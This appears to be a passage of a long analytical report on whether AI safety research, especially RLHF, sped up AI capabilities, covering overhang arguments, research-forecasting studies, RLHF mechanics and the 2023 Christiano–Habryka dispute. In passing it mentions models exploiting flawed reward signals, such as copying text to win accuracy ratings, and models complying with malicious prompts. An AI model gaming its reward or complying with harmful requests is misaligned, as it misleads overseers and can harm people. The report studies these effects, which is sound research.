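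The argument is a reasonable starting point, because companies have a lot of money and many clever employees, and an outsider who thinks they have all missed something is usually wrong. But a method can be neglected for reasons other than its value. Christiano himself recalled in 2023 that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. If so, the lack of commercial interest showed only that people expected the method to fail, and was weak evidence of what it would be worth if it worked. His team then got it to work, and he called the first project "surprisingly successful", so the earlier lack of interest was no longer much evidence against the method's value.

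Conjecture argued more generally that markets are efficient only under heavy competition, when people with the relevant information work to make them so. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. Christiano's view that the field kept undervaluing simple approaches also counts against the efficiency argument. He described RLHF as a typical case of the simple approach, in which you make the model large and train it directly on what you care about. If he was right, the field's neglect of RLHF was poor evidence that RLHF had little value.

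Someone could have tested the efficiency argument by offering customers two versions of the same model at the same price, one of them trained with RLHF. If most customers had bought only the RLHF version while few commercial teams were working on the method, the argument would have failed. OpenAI's InstructGPT results of March 2022 came close to such a test, although people's preferences in an experiment are weaker evidence than their purchases. Anyone relying on the argument should have become less confident in it after those results, which came eight months before ChatGPT.

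### The risk of holding back

Christiano also argued in 2023 that avoiding RLHF would have drawbacks. If nobody drew out what models could do, leaving an "overhang" of unused ability, he wrote, people would underestimate the models for longer. Progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt when people realised their mistake. He thought this and similar effects would cancel most of the benefit of going slower.

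Cotra had described much the same danger in 2021. If researchers didn't try to make models useful on tasks like giving advice, the models might suddenly go from "not-that-useful to extraordinarily useful". She wasn't sure how plausible this was, and doubted the strong version because she expected markets to be fairly efficient. Her doubt exposes a conflict with the previous argument. A large overhang can build up only if companies are slow to exploit valuable methods, and in that case the fact that they are ignoring a method doesn't show that it lacks value.

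In a hypothetical example, a model starts with an ability score of 30 and gains 10 points a year as companies make it larger. A new training method adds 20 points no matter when people start using it.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method used at once | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Method held back until year 3 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Method used at once, and revenue raises growth to 15 points a year | 50 | 65 | 80 | 95 | 110 |

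If AI becomes dangerous at 90 points, holding the method back, as in the second row, doesn't delay the danger compared with the first row, and the model jumps 30 points in one year. Christiano had this case in mind. In the third row, early use brings in money that speeds up everything else, and the model reaches 90 points 16 months sooner. The disagreement is largely about how strong that feedback is.

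Conjecture replied that there is no clear difference between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities sooner. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, the technique was little known outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on language models. Once it became widely known, companies trained their models to reason this way and the models became significantly more capable. Conjecture thought it was good that the years of obscurity had, in its view, slowed progress considerably. It also pointed out that nobody has a theory of which abilities are safe in which model, so drawing them all out as fast as possible is a gamble.

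Christiano could accept this history and still think the delay was worth little, because he expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous. On that view, an extra year early on is worth less than a calmer year near the end. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* scored safety papers by how much they depended on capable models, and its results give this view some support. More capable models often helped, for instance by showing the behaviours under study more often and more realistically. But only 7.3 percent of the most cited quarter of papers depended on the most advanced models, so researchers could have done most of the influential work without them.

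The overhang argument would be much weaker if methods that stayed obscure for years spread no more abruptly than methods published immediately, or if early use clearly made companies scale up faster. RLHF fits the argument poorly. Researchers had been publishing on it since 2017, yet at the end of 2022 the public very suddenly discovered what language models could do. Christiano attributed much of ChatGPT's impact to the gap between what people thought these models could do and what they could actually do. Five years of published research had not closed that gap, which suggests that avoiding an overhang was a better reason to release products early than to do the research.

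## The case that nobody could have known which findings would spill over

Someone can be confident that a field will produce spillovers without knowing which of its papers will produce them. Similarly, a fire insurer can estimate how many of its customers' houses will burn down next year but not which ones. On this view, Critch and others may have been right that companies would use some safety research, but nobody could have picked out the few findings that mattered.

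The uses of a finding are hard to forecast because they often depend on things nobody has invented yet. In a 2017 paper, Christiano and his colleagues demonstrated RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. To predict ChatGPT from that paper, a reader would also have had to predict language models good enough to hold a worthwhile conversation. Interpretability researchers faced the same difficulty with H3, a later language model architecture that drew on their work.

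Another reason is that a few results usually account for much of a field's impact. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 137,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The median grant led to papers with 116 citations in total, but the mean was 291 because a minority of grants led to far more.

Rare outcomes are hard to pick out even with good judgement. Suppose a funder is considering 100 safety projects, two of which would produce a large spillover, and an adviser correctly classifies 80 percent of each kind. On average, the adviser would flag 1.6 of the two dangerous projects and 19.6 of the 98 harmless ones, so only about one flagged project in thirteen would be dangerous. That is still nearly four times the base rate of one in fifty, so the advice would be useful, but a funder who followed it would turn down many harmless projects.

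Nobody has scored enough forecasts of AI spillovers to show whether people can do even this well. But researchers have studied where other technologies came from and how well people predict whether research will succeed.

### Tracing technologies back to their origins

In the 1960s the US Defense Department ran Project Hindsight to find out what it was getting for its research spending. Teams of scientists and engineers took 20 weapon systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, and identified what was new in each compared with earlier equipment that did much the same job. They then traced each novelty back through files and interviews to the people who had the original idea. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

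The Department concluded that research was most likely to be useful when somebody had a military problem in mind. About 61 percent of the events aimed to meet the needs of a specific system. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), an early draft called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small", and the Department changed the wording after government supporters of basic research expressed concern.

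The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected science, responded with a study called TRACES. Its researchers followed the histories of five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video tape recorder, as far back as the 1850s. About 70 percent of the events they found were research with no particular application in mind, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

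One of the five innovations was magnetic ferrites, which engineers used in early computer memory. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, their history began with crystal chemistry in 1895 and continued through work in telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism. Ferrites had no commercial use until computers arrived in the early 1950s. No chemist in 1895 could have predicted that crystal chemistry would contribute to computer memory.

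The medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps also set out to answer Hindsight, doubting that lessons from weapons applied to medicine. In 1976 they published a study of the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine. With help from experts, they chose the key earlier articles and classified 62 percent of them as basic research. They also found that 41 percent of the key articles had no clinical aim at the time.

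| | Project Hindsight | TRACES | Comroe and Dripps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 20 weapon systems | 5 civilian innovations | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine |
| What the researchers counted | New ideas, nearly all since 1945 | Research events since the 1850s | Key articles |
| Main conclusion | Recent undirected science contributed little | About 70% of events were undirected research | 62% of key articles were basic research |

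Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Hindsight's teams concentrated on work done after the Second World War, so they missed most of the older science. They also compared each weapon with a predecessor, which excluded any science that both relied on. The TRACES researchers chose entirely new products and traced each one only up to its introduction, so they left out later engineering.

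The two groups also sorted events differently. Developing a new material might count as undirected research under the TRACES definitions and as technology under Hindsight's. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out that Hindsight's teams gave every event equal weight, so the invention of the transistor counted the same as a minor improvement to a torpedo. If a few results matter far more than the rest, a count of events is a poor measure of where the impact came from.

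Comroe and Dripps's figure is no more secure. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the original method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. With their own method, based on databases of papers, they classified between 2 and 21 percent of the research behind five advances as basic. But their method sorted papers by journal, and Grant later called it "too crude" in an email quoted in Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science”* (2010).

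All of these studies also start from successes, which limits what they can show about foresight. Someone who traces a missile back to 40 useful ideas learns nothing about the similar ideas that led nowhere, and so can't say whether anyone could have told the two groups apart at the time.

Hindsight's teams had to work backwards from the weapons because contributors, particularly to more basic research, were "infrequently aware of many eventual applications" of what they had discovered. That is a reason not to expect too much from the impact statements that AI researchers write about their own papers. Over 80 percent of the events were used in more than one weapon system, so a researcher could know the intended use of a finding and still miss the others. A spillover from safety research to capabilities is likewise a use other than the intended one.

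Work on the LANCE missile began after someone gave an assurance that the necessary science and technology were in hand, yet about 41 percent of the events behind the missile came after development started. If the missile's planners couldn't tell how much they still had to invent, it must be harder for an outsider to predict which future inventions will make a safety paper useful.

Recognised experts weren't always good judges of research. Hindsight's teams examined a sample of important scientific contributions by people outside the accepted group of experts. In each case, the researcher's peers had known about the approach but disagreed about its merit, and the researcher had moved away and found new funding.

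But one of Hindsight's conclusions counts against the view that uptake is unforeseeable. The final report suggests that research is most likely to be used when the scientist knows which engineers need it and the engineers know which scientist is working on their problem. An observer can check both conditions in advance. Both favored RLHF, since OpenAI employed people developing the method as well as people building large language models.

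The time spans also differ. ChatGPT appeared about five years after the 2017 paper on RLHF, while the undirected research in TRACES typically preceded the innovation by decades. A chemist's inability in 1895 to foresee an innovation decades away doesn't show that a well-informed person in 2020 couldn't see two years ahead.

### What grant reviewers can tell in advance

Grant reviewers provide a better test, because they score projects before anyone does the work. The NIH converts its reviewers' scores to percentiles, where 0 is the best and 100 the worst. Several studies have found that reviewers' scores predict later impact, as Clancy notes in *What does peer review know?*, but the size of the effect matters a lot here.

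Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, funding and careers. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer patents building on the research, so reviewers seem to have noticed something they couldn't have learned from a CV.

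Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and found the scores much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, the scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations.

They also tested how well the scores separated grants with more citations than the median from grants with fewer. If you pick one grant from each group at random, the more cited one has the better score about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, a percentile of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

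Both analyses can be right. Fang and colleagues removed the weaker applications, which are the easiest to tell apart from the best ones. The average difference is also small compared with the variation between grants. In Li and Agha's sample, a score ten points better went with about 96 more citations, but the standard deviation of citations was 574. A difference of 96 is easy to detect across 100,000 grants but almost useless for choosing between two of them.

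Reviewers seem to be slightly better at predicting rare, spectacular successes than at predicting citations as a whole. Li and Agha estimate that a score about ten points worse went with roughly 22 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent of their year, which is bigger than the drop in citations overall. So exceptional results aren't pure luck, at least among grants that the NIH chose to fund.

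However, grant reviewers look for good science, while someone forecasting a spillover has to look for a use the applicant didn't intend. Of these results, the patent figure comes closest to measuring uptake, and it is evidence that reviewers can foresee a little of that uptake on average. But the NIH wants its research to find medical uses, so many of those patents are hoped-for results rather than side effects.

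### Forecasting the results of experiments

People do better at predicting what an experiment will find. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on prediction markets in which psychologists bet on whether published findings would hold up when another team repeated the experiment. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives or messages. The average of their forecasts beat 96 percent of the individual experts, and seniority and citations were poor guides to who forecast well.

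In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed neuroscientists two versions of a recent paper's summary, one with altered results, and asked which was real. Language models given the same test did considerably better.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a similar contest for AI research. Each question described two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as two ways to get around a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on standard tests. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it look up earlier papers. They also recruited five experts in language processing for each of five topics and took each group's majority view.

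| Forecasters | Task | Cases | Correct | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists in prediction markets | Will a published finding replicate? | 41 | 71% | 61% for always answering no |
| Neuroscientists | Which summary has the real results? | 200 | 63% | 50% for guessing |
| Language models | The same | 200 | 81% | 50% for guessing |
| AI researchers, majority of five | Which idea did better? | 45 | 49% | 50% for guessing |
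| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | The same | 45 | 64% | 50% for guessing |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | The same, all AI fields | 1,585 | 77% | 50% for guessing |

The AI researchers did no better than chance, although 68 percent of them had published on the topic they were judging. Wen and colleagues picked the best performer on each topic after seeing the results, and even that team would have got only 60 percent. The trained system's 29 correct answers came from only 45 questions, and someone guessing would do as well about 4 percent of the time. But the system's result on 1,585 pairs can't be luck, and it also got 63.6 percent on unpublished ideas that it couldn't have read about.

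Past papers contained enough information to predict many of these results, so "nobody could have known" is too strong if it means that the information was missing. But the experts couldn't use that information, and neither could ordinary language models in 2025, which did about as well as chance without the special training.

By late 2026 general-purpose models had become useful at a related task, predicting how much a proposed change would raise or lower a machine learning program's score. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five models on this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collecting 288 proposals across eight tasks and analysing 269. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 percent of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the results. The figure ranged from 39 percent for recognising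 dog breeds to 94 percent for detecting toxic comments.

All five models tended to underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. A forecaster with incomplete information ought to make predictions that are less extreme than the outcomes, although Bansal and colleagues treat the underestimation as a shortcoming. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who accounted for 49 percent of the variation would have predicted an improvement of only about 1. So even a good forecaster will usually underestimate the rare, very large effects, which matter most for spillovers.

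Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments. It also repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds, and the scores varied between repetitions. It estimated that the unavoidable error was at least about a fifth of the typical change in score between successive experiments.

Giving a forecaster more to read may not help much. In *rTaste* (2026), six leading models proposed small experiments based on a recent paper, set a threshold for each, and predicted whether the result would reach it. Their own reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage over a model that saw only the original paper and the experiment plans.

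People may be better than models at knowing when they are guessing. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, human experts answered only about 20 percent of the questions correctly, and some models did slightly better. But the experts were right about 80 percent of the time on questions they considered predictable and only 5 percent of the time on those they considered hopeless. The models' confidence was not a comparable guide to their accuracy. An expert with a poor average score could therefore still help a funder by saying which safety projects will clearly help companies and which are too hard to predict.

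### Whether it works and who will use it

These forecasters had an easier job than someone predicting a spillover. They knew what the experiment was, how the researchers would measure success and roughly when the results would arrive. A funder worried about spillovers needs to know whether other people will use the result years later, for what, and how much it will speed up their work.

Knowing that a method will work may barely change the forecast of whether it will be adopted. In a hypothetical example, a proposed training method has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, there is a 20 percent chance that the other inventions it needs will arrive within five years, and if they do, a 50 percent chance that a large company will adopt it. The chance of adoption is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 percent. Someone who could perfectly predict experimental results would revise this to either 10 percent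 or zero, but that ability would not help them predict the other two steps.

By the end of 2017, Christiano's team had shown that RLHF could work. The main uncertainties were whether it would carry over to language models and whether anyone would pay for the result. A forecaster who was very good at predicting experiments could have helped with the first question, but the second depended on customers, investors and competitors.

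Scaling laws are somewhat different, because the experimental result is itself a reason to build a larger model. Someone who could predict the result was close to predicting its use, but would still have had to guess how much companies would spend.

Most of the tests on AI research don't measure whether ideas get used. Wen and colleagues count an idea as the winner if it scored better on more benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models that learned to match or beat leading ones at picking successful ideas, but it also defines success as a better result on a public leaderboard. An idea can make a product much easier to sell despite modest benchmark scores, or go unused even if it wins on every benchmark.

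*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test of uptake. Li and colleagues gave language models the papers a research community had published up to a certain date, asked for up to five ideas the community would pursue next, and compared those ideas with later papers. They did this 624 times across 52 topics. Models in the Qwen2.5 family scored higher than GPT-4.1, but they also made broader forecasts, which are easier to fulfil. Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the advantage came from this. Critch's twenty-year forecast for preference learning is similarly broad.

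AI systems have also become good at forecasting events outside the laboratory. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a July 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute that AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, on a test called ForecastBench. Such models may help forecast the uptake of a method, since whether a company will earn a certain sum from it by a certain date is an ordinary question about the world, but somebody has to think of the question first.

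None of these tests covers how much a safety finding changed capabilities compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that difference, so even an AI system trained on thousands of past results would have to learn from people's estimates of it rather than from correct answers.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that nobody could have reliably picked out the individual papers that would spill over. It gives less support to the claim that nobody could have ranked the lines of research by their risk of spillover, and a ranking might be enough for a funder. Suppose 3 percent of the papers in one line and 0.3 percent in another produce a large spillover. A funder who can't predict which papers those will be could still cut the expected number of spillovers by 90 percent by funding the second line instead of the first.

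The funder can't easily tell which line is which. After each line has produced 100 papers, there is a 95 percent chance that the first has had at least one large spillover and a 26 percent chance that the second has, so the record would be quite informative. After ten papers, the chances are only 26 and 3 percent, and the most likely record for both lines is no large spillovers. Research on training language models with human feedback was still at about that stage in 2020, so a funder then had almost no track record to go on and would have had to rely on reasons like Critch's, about who would want the results.

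## Preference learning: how large the effect was and whether it would have come anyway

RLHF is the easiest of the three cases to examine because its developers recorded how they expected it to be used, and companies adopted it within about five years. Two people who knew the work well later argued about the size of its effect, which they expressed in dollars and weeks.

### How RLHF works

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word of text from the internet. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the resulting model's output looks like random web pages. This training doesn't make the model do what users ask. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote more story assignments. InstructGPT, the version they had trained on human feedback, wrote the story.

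*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, which is ordinary supervised training. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this uses people's time well. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

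The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Chess ratings work much the same way. The gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Suppose a reward model gives three answers the scores 2, 1 and −0.5.

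| Pair of scores | Difference | Chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer | Error if they do | Error if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 2 and −0.5 | 2.5 | 92% | 0.08 | 2.58 |

The error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. Training adjusts the scores to make the average error as small as possible. If people choose one answer over another nine times out of ten, the average error is smallest when the two answers' scores differ by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

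The reward model only approximates what people like, and training too hard on its scores does damage. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that light training improved a model's summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts from where it started:

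training score = r − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

If an answer scores 2 and the model has become 20 times as likely to write it, then with β = 0.2 the training score is 2 − 0.2 × ln(20) ≈ 1.4.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The idea of learning from human judgements predates OpenAI's work on it. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone described a system called TAMER in 2009, and Riad Akrour and colleagues had trained agents on people's comparisons by 2012. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's. They made it work with large neural networks, whereas Akrour had worked on small problems with features of the task chosen by hand.

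"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reported that a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. It estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the minimum wage and $25 in computing. These low costs answered the objection that human judgements were too expensive to train on.

Christiano wanted to move on to language quickly. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on language models, built a prototype using an older kind of neural network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, and later said his schedule had been about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018.

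That team (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues) published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* in 2019. They trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to continue passages from books. With only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its vivid descriptions to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Summaries went less well. The model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time from Reddit posts and 98 percent from news articles, apparently because contractors rewarded accuracy and copying is an easy way to achieve it. Someone who read the paper in 2019 could reasonably have doubted that the method would soon transform the industry.

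The 2020 paper had much stronger results. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their contractors closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Christiano, who by then led the team, recalls that the result seemed ready for use in products, and some team members began working on that.

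Their work led to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022. ChatGPT followed in November. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey of research on ChatGPT, describes ChatGPT as a version of the newer GPT-3.5 with supervised training and RLHF added. Schulman led the team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley.

### What the developers wrote about its uses

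The researchers who developed preference learning presented it from the start as useful for both capabilities and safety. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues wrote that many tasks have goals that are hard to specify, and that solving this problem would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" (reinforcement learning with large neural networks). They also hoped to make powerful systems serve complex human values. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues called applying the method to language important "both from a capability and safety perspective". They singled out dialogue because it is hard to say what a conversation should achieve without asking the person having it.

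In the broader impacts statement of their 2020 summarisation paper, Stiennon and colleagues called their methods "generic techniques" that would suit any task where people can judge the output. They expected the main benefit to be systems that do what their designers intend, unlike, for example, video recommenders that promote clickbait because they optimise a crude measure. They warned that someone could train a model to manipulate people's beliefs or make them dependent on it. They also wrote that "we are increasing the likelihood of many jobs being automated", which might cause large job losses.

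This is close to a forecast of a capabilities spillover, since a method that automates many jobs must make AI more useful. Elsewhere in the paper, they list dialogue first among possible applications. They worried about what people would do with the method, but didn't mention that sales or excitement might bring in money for larger models, or that dangerous AI might arrive sooner as a result.

By 2022 the commercial case for RLHF was explicit. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was "more cost-effective than training larger models". They also wanted a method that barely reduced performance, because companies might not adopt one that reduced it a lot. In their section on broader impacts, they discuss misuse and the concentration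 of power, but again not the pace of AI development.

### How much RLHF changed the models

People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. The reinforcement learning used less than 2 percent as much computation as GPT-3's original training (60 versus 3,640 petaflop/s-days).

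Most of the test prompts came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, which may have biased the results in its favour. But the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3, and contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences. So InstructGPT was a real improvement, at least for the things OpenAI's customers wanted.

Exam results give a very different impression. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions before and after RLHF.

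| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Graduate Record Examination, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Law school admission test | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| Average of all exams | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After RLHF, some of GPT-4's scores rose and others fell, but the average barely changed. By this measure, RLHF had almost no effect on GPT-4's knowledge or reasoning. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for written answers, because a model that can't follow instructions is hard to test fairly on them.

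*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on written questions about language and literature, shows how large that difficulty can be. Human graders gave two models trained only to predict text 2.5 and 2.7 percent of the available marks, far below the versions that their developers had trained further. The text-prediction models answered every question but rarely gave the required analysis. The gap doesn't measure the effect of RLHF alone, because the further training included other methods and the two kinds of model got different prompts. It does show that a model can have most of the relevant knowledge and still be nearly useless to someone who asks it a question.

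So the spillover came mainly from making models more useful. A forecaster in 2020 would have been right to predict that RLHF would make models easier to sell, but wrong, on average, to predict that it would raise their exam scores. Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 warning that preference learning makes models more capable is harder to judge, because its accuracy depends on whether following instructions counts as a general capability.

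### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics and programming. If this training grew out of RLHF, estimates based on ChatGPT leave out much of the effect.

Both methods end with the same step, in which a model writes answers, something scores them and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. But in one of them a checker replaces the reward model, which is the part that comes from preference learning. The rest is older than RLHF for language models. As Ziegler and colleagues point out, researchers were using reinforcement learning to improve translations and summaries by 2015, with scores computed by comparing the text to a human-written version. Those scores measured quality poorly. The correctness of an answer to a mathematics problem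 is a much better target, and the idea of using it didn't depend on research into human feedback.

The staff overlap is clearer. Schulman created PPO, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and led the work on ChatGPT. He is now at Thinking Machines, which offers AI researchers a service for training models. According to daily.dev's summary of a recent interview, he discussed training models together with the verifiers that check their answers. RLHF also gave OpenAI practice running reinforcement learning on large language models. Christiano recalls that the 2019 project required building a lot of infrastructure.

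However, a company's reinforcement learning specialists would be the natural people to do either job. Web Directions' *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* summarises an interview with Ashvin Nair, who moved from OpenAI to the coding company Cursor and observed that the major AI companies had converged on similar approaches to reinforcement learning. That could mean each company would have found the approach without the others, or that researchers took it with them when they changed jobs. RLHF probably sped up the later work somewhat, since it left OpenAI with working tools and experienced people, but the evidence doesn't support crediting RLHF with all of that work.

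### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In January 2023, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought supervised training worked nearly as well and companies could fix many obvious problems in other ways. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. An extra $10 billion would then be an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano was probably happy to agree with that.

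They still disagreed about how much the extra investment would speed up AI. Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5 percent increase in total investment might bring forward AI with general, human-like abilities by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought this money would be three to five times as effective as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards such AI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's own estimate was higher than that, partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

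| What sped up AI | Whose estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | Perhaps a few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

These are guesses, as both men said. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

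The figures for ChatGPT may include effects that weren't due to RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought the public would soon have realised how good language models were anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. On his view, much of the $10 billion would have arrived anyway, a few months later.

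Other commenters thought a free and convenient chat window explained most of the excitement. One commenter who had tried to hold conversations with an earlier model disagreed, because ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. ChatGPT also seemed to remember more of a conversation, which had nothing to do with RLHF.

### Whether supervised training would have done the job

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He pointed to two versions of GPT-3.5, one with supervised training and one with RLHF, and said comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference. Habryka replied that writing enough good conversations would have been much more trouble. He also thought it would have been harder to stop the model from saying controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

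In the InstructGPT paper, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version with only the supervised step about 73 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this to a score difference of ln(0.734/0.266), or about 1.0. InstructGPT's 85 percent win rate over plain GPT-3 converts to about 1.7. If the differences add up as the formula assumes, the RLHF steps produced nearly three fifths of the improvement and supervised training produced the rest. This estimate is rough, because the same method puts the supervised model slightly below GPT-3 with a good prompt, whereas Ouyang and colleagues found it above.

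That is weaker evidence against Christiano's position than it looks, because the comparison wasn't between equal efforts. The RLHF version had all the supervised examples plus a large set of rankings, and its final step used about twelve times as much computation as supervised training did. Stiennon and colleagues had the same problem in 2020. They said their data was so expensive to collect that they couldn't also pay for an equal amount of high-quality human summaries to train on. So when people most needed to know how much difference RLHF made, the experiment that would have shown it was missing.

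Meta provided better evidence for Christiano a few months after the dispute. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. People judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65 percent of the time, and equal to or better than GPT-4's 43 percent of the time.

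LIMA shows that a good underlying model needs very little further training to become a decent assistant. But LIMA and DaVinci003 were built on different underlying models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Zhou and colleagues also chose their 1,000 examples after ChatGPT was released, which made it much easier to know what style a good assistant should have.

LIMA was weaker where Habryka expected supervised training to struggle. It responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Its training data included just 13 safety examples, so adding more could probably have improved it with little effort. RLHF did not guarantee safety either, since InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when the result might be harmful. But RLHF made it convenient to change a model's behaviour by changing what contractors rewarded.

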